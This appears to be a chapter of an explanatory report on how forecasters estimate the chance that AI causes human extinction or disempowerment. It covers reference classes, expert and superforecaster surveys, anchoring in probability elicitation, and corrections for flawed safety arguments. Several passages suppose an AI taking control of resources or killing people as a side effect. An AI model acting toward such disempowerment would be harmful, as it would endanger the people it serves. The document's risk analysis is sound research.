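Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much survivorship could distort their result. Suppose that species like ours typically last 1,000 years, and that developing science is a single chance event that typically takes a million years. A few lucky species would still develop science before dying out, but after only about 1,000 years on average, because hardly any would survive much longer. Humanity's 200,000-year history is therefore evidence against such a high extinction rate, even after allowing for survivorship. In this model, correcting for survivorship never doubles their upper limits on the extinction rate.

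The correction could be much larger if developing science always took close to 200,000 years, because then every species with scientists would have survived that long, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing doesn't seem to have been fixed. They also checked their limits against the extinction rates of other mammals, which are less affected by this bias because humans can still be here to record those extinctions.

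For the same reason, survivorship bias only partly undermines the count of inventions. If one threatening invention in three killed everyone, most people who made such a list would have made it early, when it had only one or two entries. A list of nine is therefore still some evidence that the rate is lower. Freitas-Groff adds that survivorship bias matters less for dangers such as nuclear war and engineered disease, because they are recent.

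### Control without extinction

Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of the resources now available to humans AI might control within fifty years. His estimates range from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%, far above his averages for extinction. The size of the gap surprised him. He explains it partly by noting that past inventions have often transformed the world but have never ended humanity. Humans and their organizations have also taken over a large share of the world's resources, and AI already looks able to run much of the economy.

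A share of resources is not a probability of extinction, which weakens this comparison. If AI were certain to control 20% of the economy and no more, its chance of taking over the world would be zero. Some of the data are also hard to interpret. For example, they include company assets as resources that organizations control, although people own and run the companies. AI systems could also control a large part of the economy by this measure while people still directed them.

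The species class, which he trusts most, doesn't show the gap. On the arithmetic mean, newly dominant species take 5.99% of resources and cause 6.69% of other species to die out. The gap comes from classes he considers less informative, such as governments and companies, which he used only for the question about resources. It is still reasonable to conclude that control is more likely than extinction, but the better argument is that humans could be disempowered without going extinct.

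### Choosing a class

Any event belongs to many classes, and each may give a different probability. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class in 1949. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it is not really a problem, since probabilities are always the predictions of some model. Even if that is right, a forecaster still has to choose a model for AI.

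Yudkowsky calls arguments over which past cases to compare AI to "reference class tennis". The economist Robin Hanson compared advanced AI to the arrival of farming and industry, each of which made growth much faster, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Another writer compared it to prophecies of a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life. Each comparison gives the answer its author already expected, and none can be used to show that the others are wrong.

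Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many possible reference classes, but he thinks some are more plausible than others and that the spread of their estimates helps to show what range is reasonable. The estimates also show which comparison a forecaster needs to reach a particular answer. Among his individual classes, only the megafauna extinctions give a probability of extinction near or above one half, so anyone who wants to use that figure has to explain why AI would be like humans arriving in Australia rather than like the average great ape.

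Yudkowsky mainly objects to people using the outside view to end an argument. They choose a class of past cases, cite how often the outcome occurred in it, and dismiss any further detail as an excuse. He thinks this is fair for homework, because assignments are so similar. But superhuman AI differs from the invention of farming far more than one assignment differs from another, so knowing how AI works might improve the forecast. Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion and had long debated the details. He sees the difference between the inside and outside views as a matter of degree.

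Narayanan and Kapoor object that comparisons with animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Their point about losing control bears heavily on the conditional extinction probability, but their point about building it doesn't, because that probability assumes that superhuman AI has arrived. An insurer's estimates might vary by 20%, but Freitas-Groff's highest estimate is more than 1,600 times his lowest, so we can't get a precise probability from his reference classes.

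Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should only be a starting point. He suggests adjusting the starting estimate according to how strongly each further argument favors extinction, expressed as a ratio. For example, a 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24. Evidence that is five times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't changes the odds to 5 to 24, or about 17%. The same evidence raises a starting estimate of 0.03% to only 0.15%. To reach 50%, a forecaster who starts at 4% needs evidence that favors extinction by 24 to 1, and one who starts at 0.03% needs more than 3,000 to 1.

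## Asking experts and forecasters for a number

Another way to estimate the risk is to ask AI experts or skilled forecasters how likely they think a disaster is. They can consider every argument and past case they know. Thousands of people have answered, and the medians range from 0.38% to 25%, partly because people disagree and partly because the questions were about different outcomes.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
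|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 29 AI experts | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 2,778 published AI researchers, split between three wordings | Fall 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5%, 5% and 10% |
| 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
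| The forecasting panel's experts | May–June 2026 | AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% if progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Only the first two rows are about extinction alone. The others also count outcomes that leave most people alive.

### The 2022 tournament

The first two rows come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other threats. They discussed the questions in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organizers gave prizes for good explanations, so participants had a reason to persuade one another.

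Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster also gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure suggests that the superforecasters expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction and the experts about 25%, though dividing medians is as rough as multiplying them. So the two groups disagreed much more about how likely an AI catastrophe was than about how likely one was to kill nearly everyone.

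The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. These forecasts imply that fewer than 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, about a tenth of the share their forecasts imply for AI.

In the team discussions, skeptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organize, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. Other forecasters replied that an AI might kill people as a side effect, by using up resources they need or by making the planet too cold to live on, and that it might only have to succeed once. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of this discussion did not materially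 change either side's views.

Each side had reason to discount the other. Superforecasters have a good record, but mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to AI or the distant future. The experts know more about the technology but may be more prone to groupthink. The two groups could not determine from their discussion which weakness was worse.

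The answers behind the medians also varied enormously. The highest superforecaster answer for human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Most of the AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty. A different sample of 29 experts could easily have produced a median of 1% or 10%.

When the organizers asked the two groups to divide an extra $10,000 among projects to reduce existential risks, both gave AI the largest share. But in a survey after the tournament, when asked to imagine allocating $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded relative to its risk, without thinking that it deserved the most money overall.

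### Whether worried researchers were more likely to answer

The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues had a much larger sample, but only about 15% of the roughly 20,000 people they contacted took part. If people who worry about AI were much more likely to reply, the 5% median would exaggerate how worried the field is. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, gives several reasons to think this did not happen.

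The survey's invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients had no reason to expect questions about extinction. Respondents received $50, which gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to take part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Even if those who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, including them would leave the median estimate for extinction at 5%, because so many respondents gave exactly that answer.

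People who devote their careers to AI risk can't be responsible for the 5% median. The strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines before the survey, having discussed them a few times at most. Also, only about 10% of all respondents said they had a particular interest in the subject.

Some bias remains. Women were only about two thirds as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who were undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, and their median estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment were higher. Both biases are small, and they affect the results in different directions.

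But the evidence that the survey is unbiased also makes 5% a weaker expert estimate. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about the question has not weighed the arguments, however much they know about training neural networks. The figure is good evidence that ordinary AI researchers don't dismiss the danger, but much weaker evidence that the danger is close to 5%. AI Impacts similarly suggests treating the answers as rough estimates that call for more dedicated study.

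It also warns against calling the result a 5% risk of extinction. Some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those than about literal extinction.

### The safety leaders and the expert panel

The 59 leaders gave a much higher median, but they answered an even broader question. It covered human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and did not mention AI, so their answers could include the risk from nuclear war or an engineered plague. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine gave 70% or more.

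Respondents also understood disempowerment in different ways. One would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. If many others held the same view, the group's median for extinction would be far below 25%.

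Selection affects these estimates, as it does the leaders' arrival dates, because people who think the risk is tiny seldom make a career of reducing it. One critic of the survey added that the summit's organizers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, then circulated memos promoting some of those ideas before polling the guests. An organizer replied that attendees held a wide range of views and that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The leaders may still be right, since someone who studies the evidence and finds it alarming may well choose to work on the problem. But we can't tell from their answers how many were already worried before they studied AI.

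Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the panel's experts estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030. The median estimate was 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, well below the figures for 2100.

In the rapid scenario, AI is at least as good as the best humans by 2030, so the 10% for 2100 is nearly a probability conditional on superhuman AI. That 10% is for catastrophe, not extinction. If 18% to 25% of AI catastrophes kill nearly everyone, as the tournament medians imply, the conditional probability of extinction by 2100 is about 2%. This is between the 1% that superforecasters gave and the 6% that AI experts gave after the 2022 tournament, assuming AGI would arrive by 2070.

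The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the panel about catastrophes from any cause. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some panelists thought AI would become so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others saw nuclear war and similar threats as large risks in their own right. AI's share therefore depends partly on whether a war that AI helps to start counts as an AI catastrophe.

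### The statements of September 2026

In September 2026 several AI researchers gave their views publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In a post agreeing with Coxon, Evan Hubinger put the probability of extinction within ten years at over 10%.

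Hubinger's warning was about AI that might soon improve itself, and he called the risk from existing systems "low", according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). He did not explain how a self-improving system would kill everyone.

Hubinger's figure includes the chance that such AI does not arrive within the ten years. If the danger comes only from superhuman AI, someone who gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2036 and puts extinction by then at 10% must put extinction at 20% if it arrives by then. The 2022 superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, less than 1/300 of Hubinger's figure, although his is for a much earlier date.

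Most of the others gave no number for extinction. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects several of their posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic, who previously worked at Google DeepMind, said Coxon's concern was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace.

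Christiano warned mainly of a "meaningful risk" that humanity would irreversibly lose control of AI very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He added that most people could die if humanity permanently lost control of a superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which also need not mean extinction. The warnings continued the following week, when another former Google DeepMind employee said that AI could kill all humans and that time to prevent it might be running out (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'*).

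These statements show that some people with inside knowledge take extinction seriously, but not how many do. Millions of people were reading the post, and researchers who agreed with Coxon had much more reason to reply than a colleague who put the risk at one in a thousand. Wang and Turner both described the concern as widespread, but neither had counted how many people shared it.

Many people also suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing shortly before it sold shares to the public. Drake Thomas, who works there, denied this and said he would give up his own stake for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well be sincere, but sincere people can still give estimates that are far too high or too low.

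Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when journalists hear "10%" from the head of a safety team, they assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. People outside the labs also read the number differently. Axios notes that researchers can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would board a plane with that chance of crashing. Gold is right that Hubinger's job doesn't make his figure as reliable as an insurer's. But declining to give a number wouldn't remove the need to judge the risk, because, as AI Impacts points out, any decision to regulate AI or leave it alone already depends on a guess about how dangerous it is.

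### Five percent or one in 15 million

How researchers ask for a probability can change the answer far more than whom they ask. The tournament's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up, people from the same sample gave their estimates by completing the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". They first saw ten examples of other probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (about 1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming a US president (about 1 in 10 million). The median estimate for extinction from any cause was now 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than the earlier 5%. For extinction by AI it was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than the earlier 2%.

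The likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to numbers already in mind. Most percentages people see in daily life lie between 1 and 99, so 5% can seem to mean "very unlikely". The same chance, written as 1 in 20, looks enormous next to the odds of being struck by lightning. The new median for extinction was close to the odds of a newborn becoming president, which suggests that the examples pulled the answers down.

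The experiment doesn't show that people really believe the lower number. At the typical rate for mammals, a species has roughly a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out by 2100. A 1 in 15 million chance would make humans more than 1,000 times as safe, even though the world has thousands of nuclear weapons. Few people who worked through that comparison would keep their answer. The respondents were more consistent about the relative size of the risk from AI, which was two fifths of the total when they answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds. They seem to have had some idea of AI's share of the risk but almost no idea how large the total was.

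The organizers also changed both the format of the answer and the examples beside it. To separate their effects, someone would have to ask for a percentage alongside examples of rare events, and for odds alongside examples of common ones. If the examples caused most of the difference in answers, survey designers could get almost any answer by choosing different examples.

AI Impacts doubts that the same problem explains its own 5%. A researcher who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers, even though they had more time to compare the risk with other rare events. AI Impacts also knows of only one experiment that has found such an extreme effect.

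One critic replied that the first of these points assumes people have a precise tiny number in mind and then round it. They may instead have only a feeling that extinction is extremely unlikely but possible, and choose whatever number looks small in the format they are given. That seems right, and it is most worrying for researchers who had never considered the question. The 50% answers are harder to dismiss, because anyone who writes 50% presumably knows it means even odds.

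The organizers ran the experiment only on the public, so the size of the effect on experts is unknown. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller than a factor of 750,000 would still be a factor of 750, and dividing the AI experts' 3% by that gives 0.004%.

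The percentage format didn't prevent the tournament's superforecasters from giving very small numbers, since they gave 0.0001% for AI extinction by 2030. This is somewhat reassuring but not conclusive, because the college graduates' median for the same question was also tiny, at 0.001%, and their answers for 2100 still fell sharply when the format changed. The best protection against this effect is to think about rare events in several formats before answering. Tournament participants had months to do this, while respondents to the 2023 survey had about fifteen minutes for the whole questionnaire.

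### Whether a good record helps

If one group had a much better forecasting record, that could be a reason to trust its extinction figure. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's answers to 38 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-year. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well, and much better than a group of educated members of the public. Both groups overestimated improvements in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did.

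It doesn't follow that the superforecasters also underestimated the risk of extinction, because most of their disagreement with the experts wasn't about whether powerful AI would arrive. In the survey after the tournament, the experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters'. It was still six times as high when both groups supposed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

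So a superforecaster who accepts that AI is advancing much faster than expected has good reason to move from about 0.2% towards 1%. To go higher, they would need evidence about what happens once superhuman AI exists. These forecasters have already underestimated AI once, which may be some evidence that they also underestimate the risk, since doubt about what machines can do might affect both judgments. But predicting how soon a computer will pass a mathematics test is very different from predicting whether a superhuman system would kill everyone.

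Extinction forecasts themselves can't be scored in any useful way. If everyone dies, nobody will be left to do it. If people are still alive in 2100, that will be almost as likely on one forecast as on the other:

$$\frac{P(\text{survival} \mid \text{risk of } 0.38\%)}{P(\text{survival} \mid \text{risk of } 3\%)} = \frac{0.9962}{0.97} \approx 1.03$$

Seventy-four more years of survival would therefore be weak evidence for the superforecasters' figure, which makes survival only about 3% more likely than the experts' figure does. If we could observe 100 Earths, we could expect to lose about three on the experts' figure and fewer than one on the superforecasters', but we can observe only one. Even Hubinger's much higher number would be hard to test, because humanity's survival to 2036 would be only 1.1 times as likely if the risk was zero as if it was 10%.

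People get better at ordinary forecasts by finding out quickly whether they were right. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies slow feedback as a basic problem with using forecasting tournaments to estimate the risk of extinction. Good short-term indicators of the long-run outcome are also hard to find. Researchers have tried two ways around these problems.

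### Predicting what other people will say

The tournament could not pay people for being right about 2050 or 2100, so its organizers rewarded them for predicting each other's answers. On each long-range question, participants gave their own probability and guessed what the other superforecasters and experts would say, with closer guesses earning better scores. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives people a reason to think carefully about a question whose answer nobody will know for decades.

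People who scored well tended to give lower risks. The next table compares everyone with the top fifth of each group.

| Extinction by AI by 2100 | All (median) | Top fifth by reciprocal score (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

Taken at face value, the better forecasters among the experts were below the average superforecaster, and the gap between the two groups had narrowed from a factor of eight to less than three. There is some evidence that people who predict others well are also more accurate on short-range questions, which would be a reason to give the lower numbers more weight.

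But five experts are too few to support a firm conclusion. The superforecasters also scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known each other's opinions.

A deeper problem, which more participants wouldn't solve, is that reciprocal scoring rewards knowing what other people think. If everyone else shared a mistaken belief about AI, a forecaster who predicted that belief perfectly would get a perfect score. A forecaster who had noticed the mistake could score well the same way, but the score would be no evidence that their own forecast was better.

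### Early warning signs

The second approach is to look for events in the next few years that would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then for plausible events that would change it substantially. They used the answers to write 75 yes-or-no questions with clear criteria for resolving each one.

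They then measured how informative the questions were. If U is extinction by AI and C is the warning event, a consistent forecaster's present belief must be the average of what they would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

A good early warning question is about an event that is both plausible and alarming. Suppose someone puts the probability of extinction at 1% and the probability of the event at 10%, and would raise their extinction estimate to 5.5% if the event happened. Their estimate must then fall to 0.5% if it doesn't happen, because 10% × 5.5% + 90% × 0.5% = 1%. Learning whether the event happened would move their estimate by 0.9 percentage points on average. A more alarming event can be less informative if it is very unlikely. If it would raise the same person's estimate to 50%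 but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the average movement would be about 0.1 points.

Eight superforecasters rated some of the new questions on this basis, alongside ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative was about AI causing many deaths and the response being ineffective. Another was about AI systems taking over administrative decisions and harming people on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The most informative popular question, about progress on controlling superintelligent AI, scored far lower.

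Even the best question gave these forecasters only about 6% of the information they would need to settle the matter. The sample was very small, and everyone in it was either a very worried expert or a fairly skeptical superforecaster. McCaslin and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the groups differ because of their training, their forecasting skill or the views they started with.

The two groups also seemed to look for different evidence. Both found questions about concrete harm informative, but the experts gave more weight than the superforecasters to whether researchers had aligned advanced AI, or made it do what people intend. One of the questions the experts found most informative was whether there would still be no AGI by 2070 that met a set of tests for alignment. If researchers build a system that passes, the experts would become much less worried, while the superforecasters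 might hardly change their minds. A series of serious accidents would be more likely to change both groups' estimates. The first questions resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues propose checking then whether forecasters change their estimates by as much as they said they would.

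## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader who isn't certain that it is sound needs a different number. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

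$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

where ¬A means that the argument has a serious flaw. The report supplies only P(X|A), and the reader has to estimate the rest.

In their example, the argument looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and gives it another one in a thousand. The result is

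$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the report, not a one-in-a-billion piece of bad luck. The same goes for a report that calls a catastrophe impossible. Its P(X|A) is zero, but P(X) is not.

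The correction matters most for extreme estimates. A flaw that adds 0.001 percentage points would double a risk of 0.001%, but would only raise a risk of 10% to 10.001%. An unknown mistake could also mean that the real risk is lower than the estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, so practically any value of P(X|¬A) will raise it. By the same reasoning, the correction will lower an estimate close to 100%.

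### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The theory is the general science behind it, the model applies the theory to the case at hand, and the calculation gets a number out of the model. An argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose:

$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

They prefer this to the usual division between parameter and model uncertainty, which leaves out errors in the arithmetic and in the background science.

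NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, more than a hundred times too young, because his theory was wrong. He worked from how fast the planet was losing heat, and nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more.

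Arguments about AI can fail in their theory, their model or their calculation. The idea that a capable system will seek power whatever its goals is a theory, and Carlsmith's six premises are a model built on it. In the 2015 multiplication of survey figures, applying one condition twice was a calculation error that halved the answer.

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how common such mistakes are. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but under one statistical model they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious flaws should be more common than retractions. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of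 the statistical results contained errors, and audits found mistakes in about 88% of spreadsheets.

These rates measure very different things. Most of the errors in the journals were in rounding or copying, and few would have changed a paper's conclusion. If a forecaster counts every slip as a flaw, P(¬A) will be high, but P(X|¬A) should then be low, because most slips don't invalidate the argument. Combining the 11% with the risk that would remain if the whole argument failed would exaggerate the danger.

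### Two particle colliders

In 1999 physicists assessed the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine near New York, would destroy the Earth by creating a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Natural particles from space have been colliding at even higher energies for billions of years without destroying the stars. From this the physicists calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

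Their argument took about thirty steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

The argument turned out to be flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for survivorship bias. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected upper limit was one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original. The case supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts can miss a serious flaw in an important safety argument, but the argument's conclusion was probably still true.

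The argument that the Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, was safe changed several times. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) reports that physicists announced in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. A CERN report then concluded that any black holes would evaporate at once, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation cast doubt on it.

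From 2008, CERN relied on a paper that made several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. The first was that any black holes the collider made should evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, natural collisions would also have made lasting black holes, and these have evidently done no harm. The collider's could be more dangerous only if black holes lost their electric charge quickly, and known physics suggests they couldn't do that without also evaporating. The third was that even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can see.

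Ord and colleagues praise this approach, because two independent arguments are much less likely to both fail than either one is to fail. If each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. This calculation holds only if the arguments are independent. Johnson notes that all five members of the group that wrote the safety report worked in CERN's own theory division, and that one of them later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion". People who want a particular answer may make the same kind of mistake in every argument.

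Johnson uses error rates from other sciences to suggest a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment was wrong, and treats this as a rough upper limit on the risk. The risk would be that high only if any flaw made disaster certain, and Johnson says that a mistaken assessment wouldn't make the collider dangerous. Ord and colleagues are more careful. They suppose that people would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument, but have no evidence that the right figure is higher.

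### Extreme estimates for AI

The formula applies to AI in both directions. Suppose a forecaster has an argument that superhuman AI, if it arrives, has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. She gives the argument a 5% chance of being flawed and thinks the risk is 5% if it is. Her probability should be

$$0.95 \times 10^{-6} + 0.05 \times 0.05 \approx 0.25\%$$

which is about 2,500 times the argument's own figure. Another forecaster has an argument that extinction is 95% likely. He gives it a 20% chance of being flawed, and in that case puts the risk at 10%. His probability should be

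$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 78\%$$

All these inputs are invented. The next table keeps each argument's chance of being flawed the same and changes only the risk if the argument is flawed.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | "One in a million", 5% chance of a flaw | "95%", 20% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 86% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 78% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 76% |
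| 0.001% | 0.00015% | 76% |

The reassuring argument can give almost any answer, depending on the risk if the argument is flawed, which the formula doesn't supply. The alarming argument gives at least 76% whatever that risk is, because the cases in which it is sound contribute 76% on their own. To get a lower figure, a critic has to show that the argument is more likely to be flawed than assumed. With a 50% chance of a flaw and a 10% risk if it is flawed, the result is about 53%.

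Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong hardly changes moderate estimates. Carlsmith's premises give a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if the systems he describes arrive. If there is a 20% chance that his argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall estimate rises to 8.3%.

The formula also shows how confident someone must be to hold an extreme view. Soares puts the chance of ruin above 90%. Even if ruin were certain when his argument is sound, and 10% likely when it is flawed, he could allow no more than an 11% chance of a flaw. At the other extreme, Thorstad's answers imply a 0.00003% chance of catastrophe given arrival. If there is a 5% chance that his reasoning is flawed, the risk when it is flawed can be no more than about 1 in 170,000.

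Either of them could reply that his number already allows for this. Someone who says 1% after thinking hard about how she might be wrong has given P(X), not P(X|A), so applying the formula would count her doubts twice. The correction is for numbers that come directly from a model, such as the product of the probabilities of several steps or the typical extinction rate of mammals.

Ord and colleagues list some ways to make a flaw less likely. Other people can repeat the calculation, one team can attack the assessment while another defends it, and a model of large disasters can be checked against smaller, more common ones. This last check would be especially useful for AI, because an argument that also predicts how often AI systems will cause smaller accidents can be tested while there is still time to act on the result.

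### How often very confident people are wrong

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project published an online calculator for working out how much to worry about AI. Users chose the probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century from a menu whose lowest option was 0.01%. People complained that they couldn't enter one in a million, and one of them thought even human-level AI was that unlikely this century.

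A blogger replied that hardly anyone can justify one-in-a-million confidence about the future of technology. Someone who can should be able to make a million predictions like "there will be no superintelligent AI this century" and be wrong about once. At 25 predictions a page, they would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*. Even experts have done far worse when predicting what technology won't do. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

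Failures like that are easy to find because people remember them, so we can't use them to estimate an error rate. But the forecast that started the argument also looks less accurate now than when it was made. The median expert on the 2026 panel gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100.

The reply also cited trivia experiments in which people who put their chance of error at one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time. Trivia can make people seem more overconfident than they are, because some questions have a tempting wrong answer. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

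Tests that ask for a range of values show a similar pattern. In the best known, from 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students to give low and high estimates for unknown quantities. Lichtenstein and colleagues report how often the true value fell outside the range.

| What the students had to give | How often the truth should fall outside | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
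| A range they were 98% sure of | 2% | 46% |
| A range they were 99.8% sure of | 0.2% | 40% |
| The lowest and highest possible values | Never | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | Not stated | 38% |

Students who were supposed to miss a tenth as often did only slightly better. Even when students gave what they called the limits of what was possible, the true value fell outside those limits nearly half the time.

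The error varied between groups. Before training, other groups' 98% ranges missed the true value 39% and 21% of the time. Alpert and Raiffa showed them their results and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning to set the low and high values further apart. The misses fell to 23% and 9%, still well above the intended 2%. *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes a warning from their report that telling people to widen their ranges isn't enough, because the results vary so much between people and between questions. For the same reason, nobody can correct an overconfident forecast about AI by multiplying it by a standard factor.

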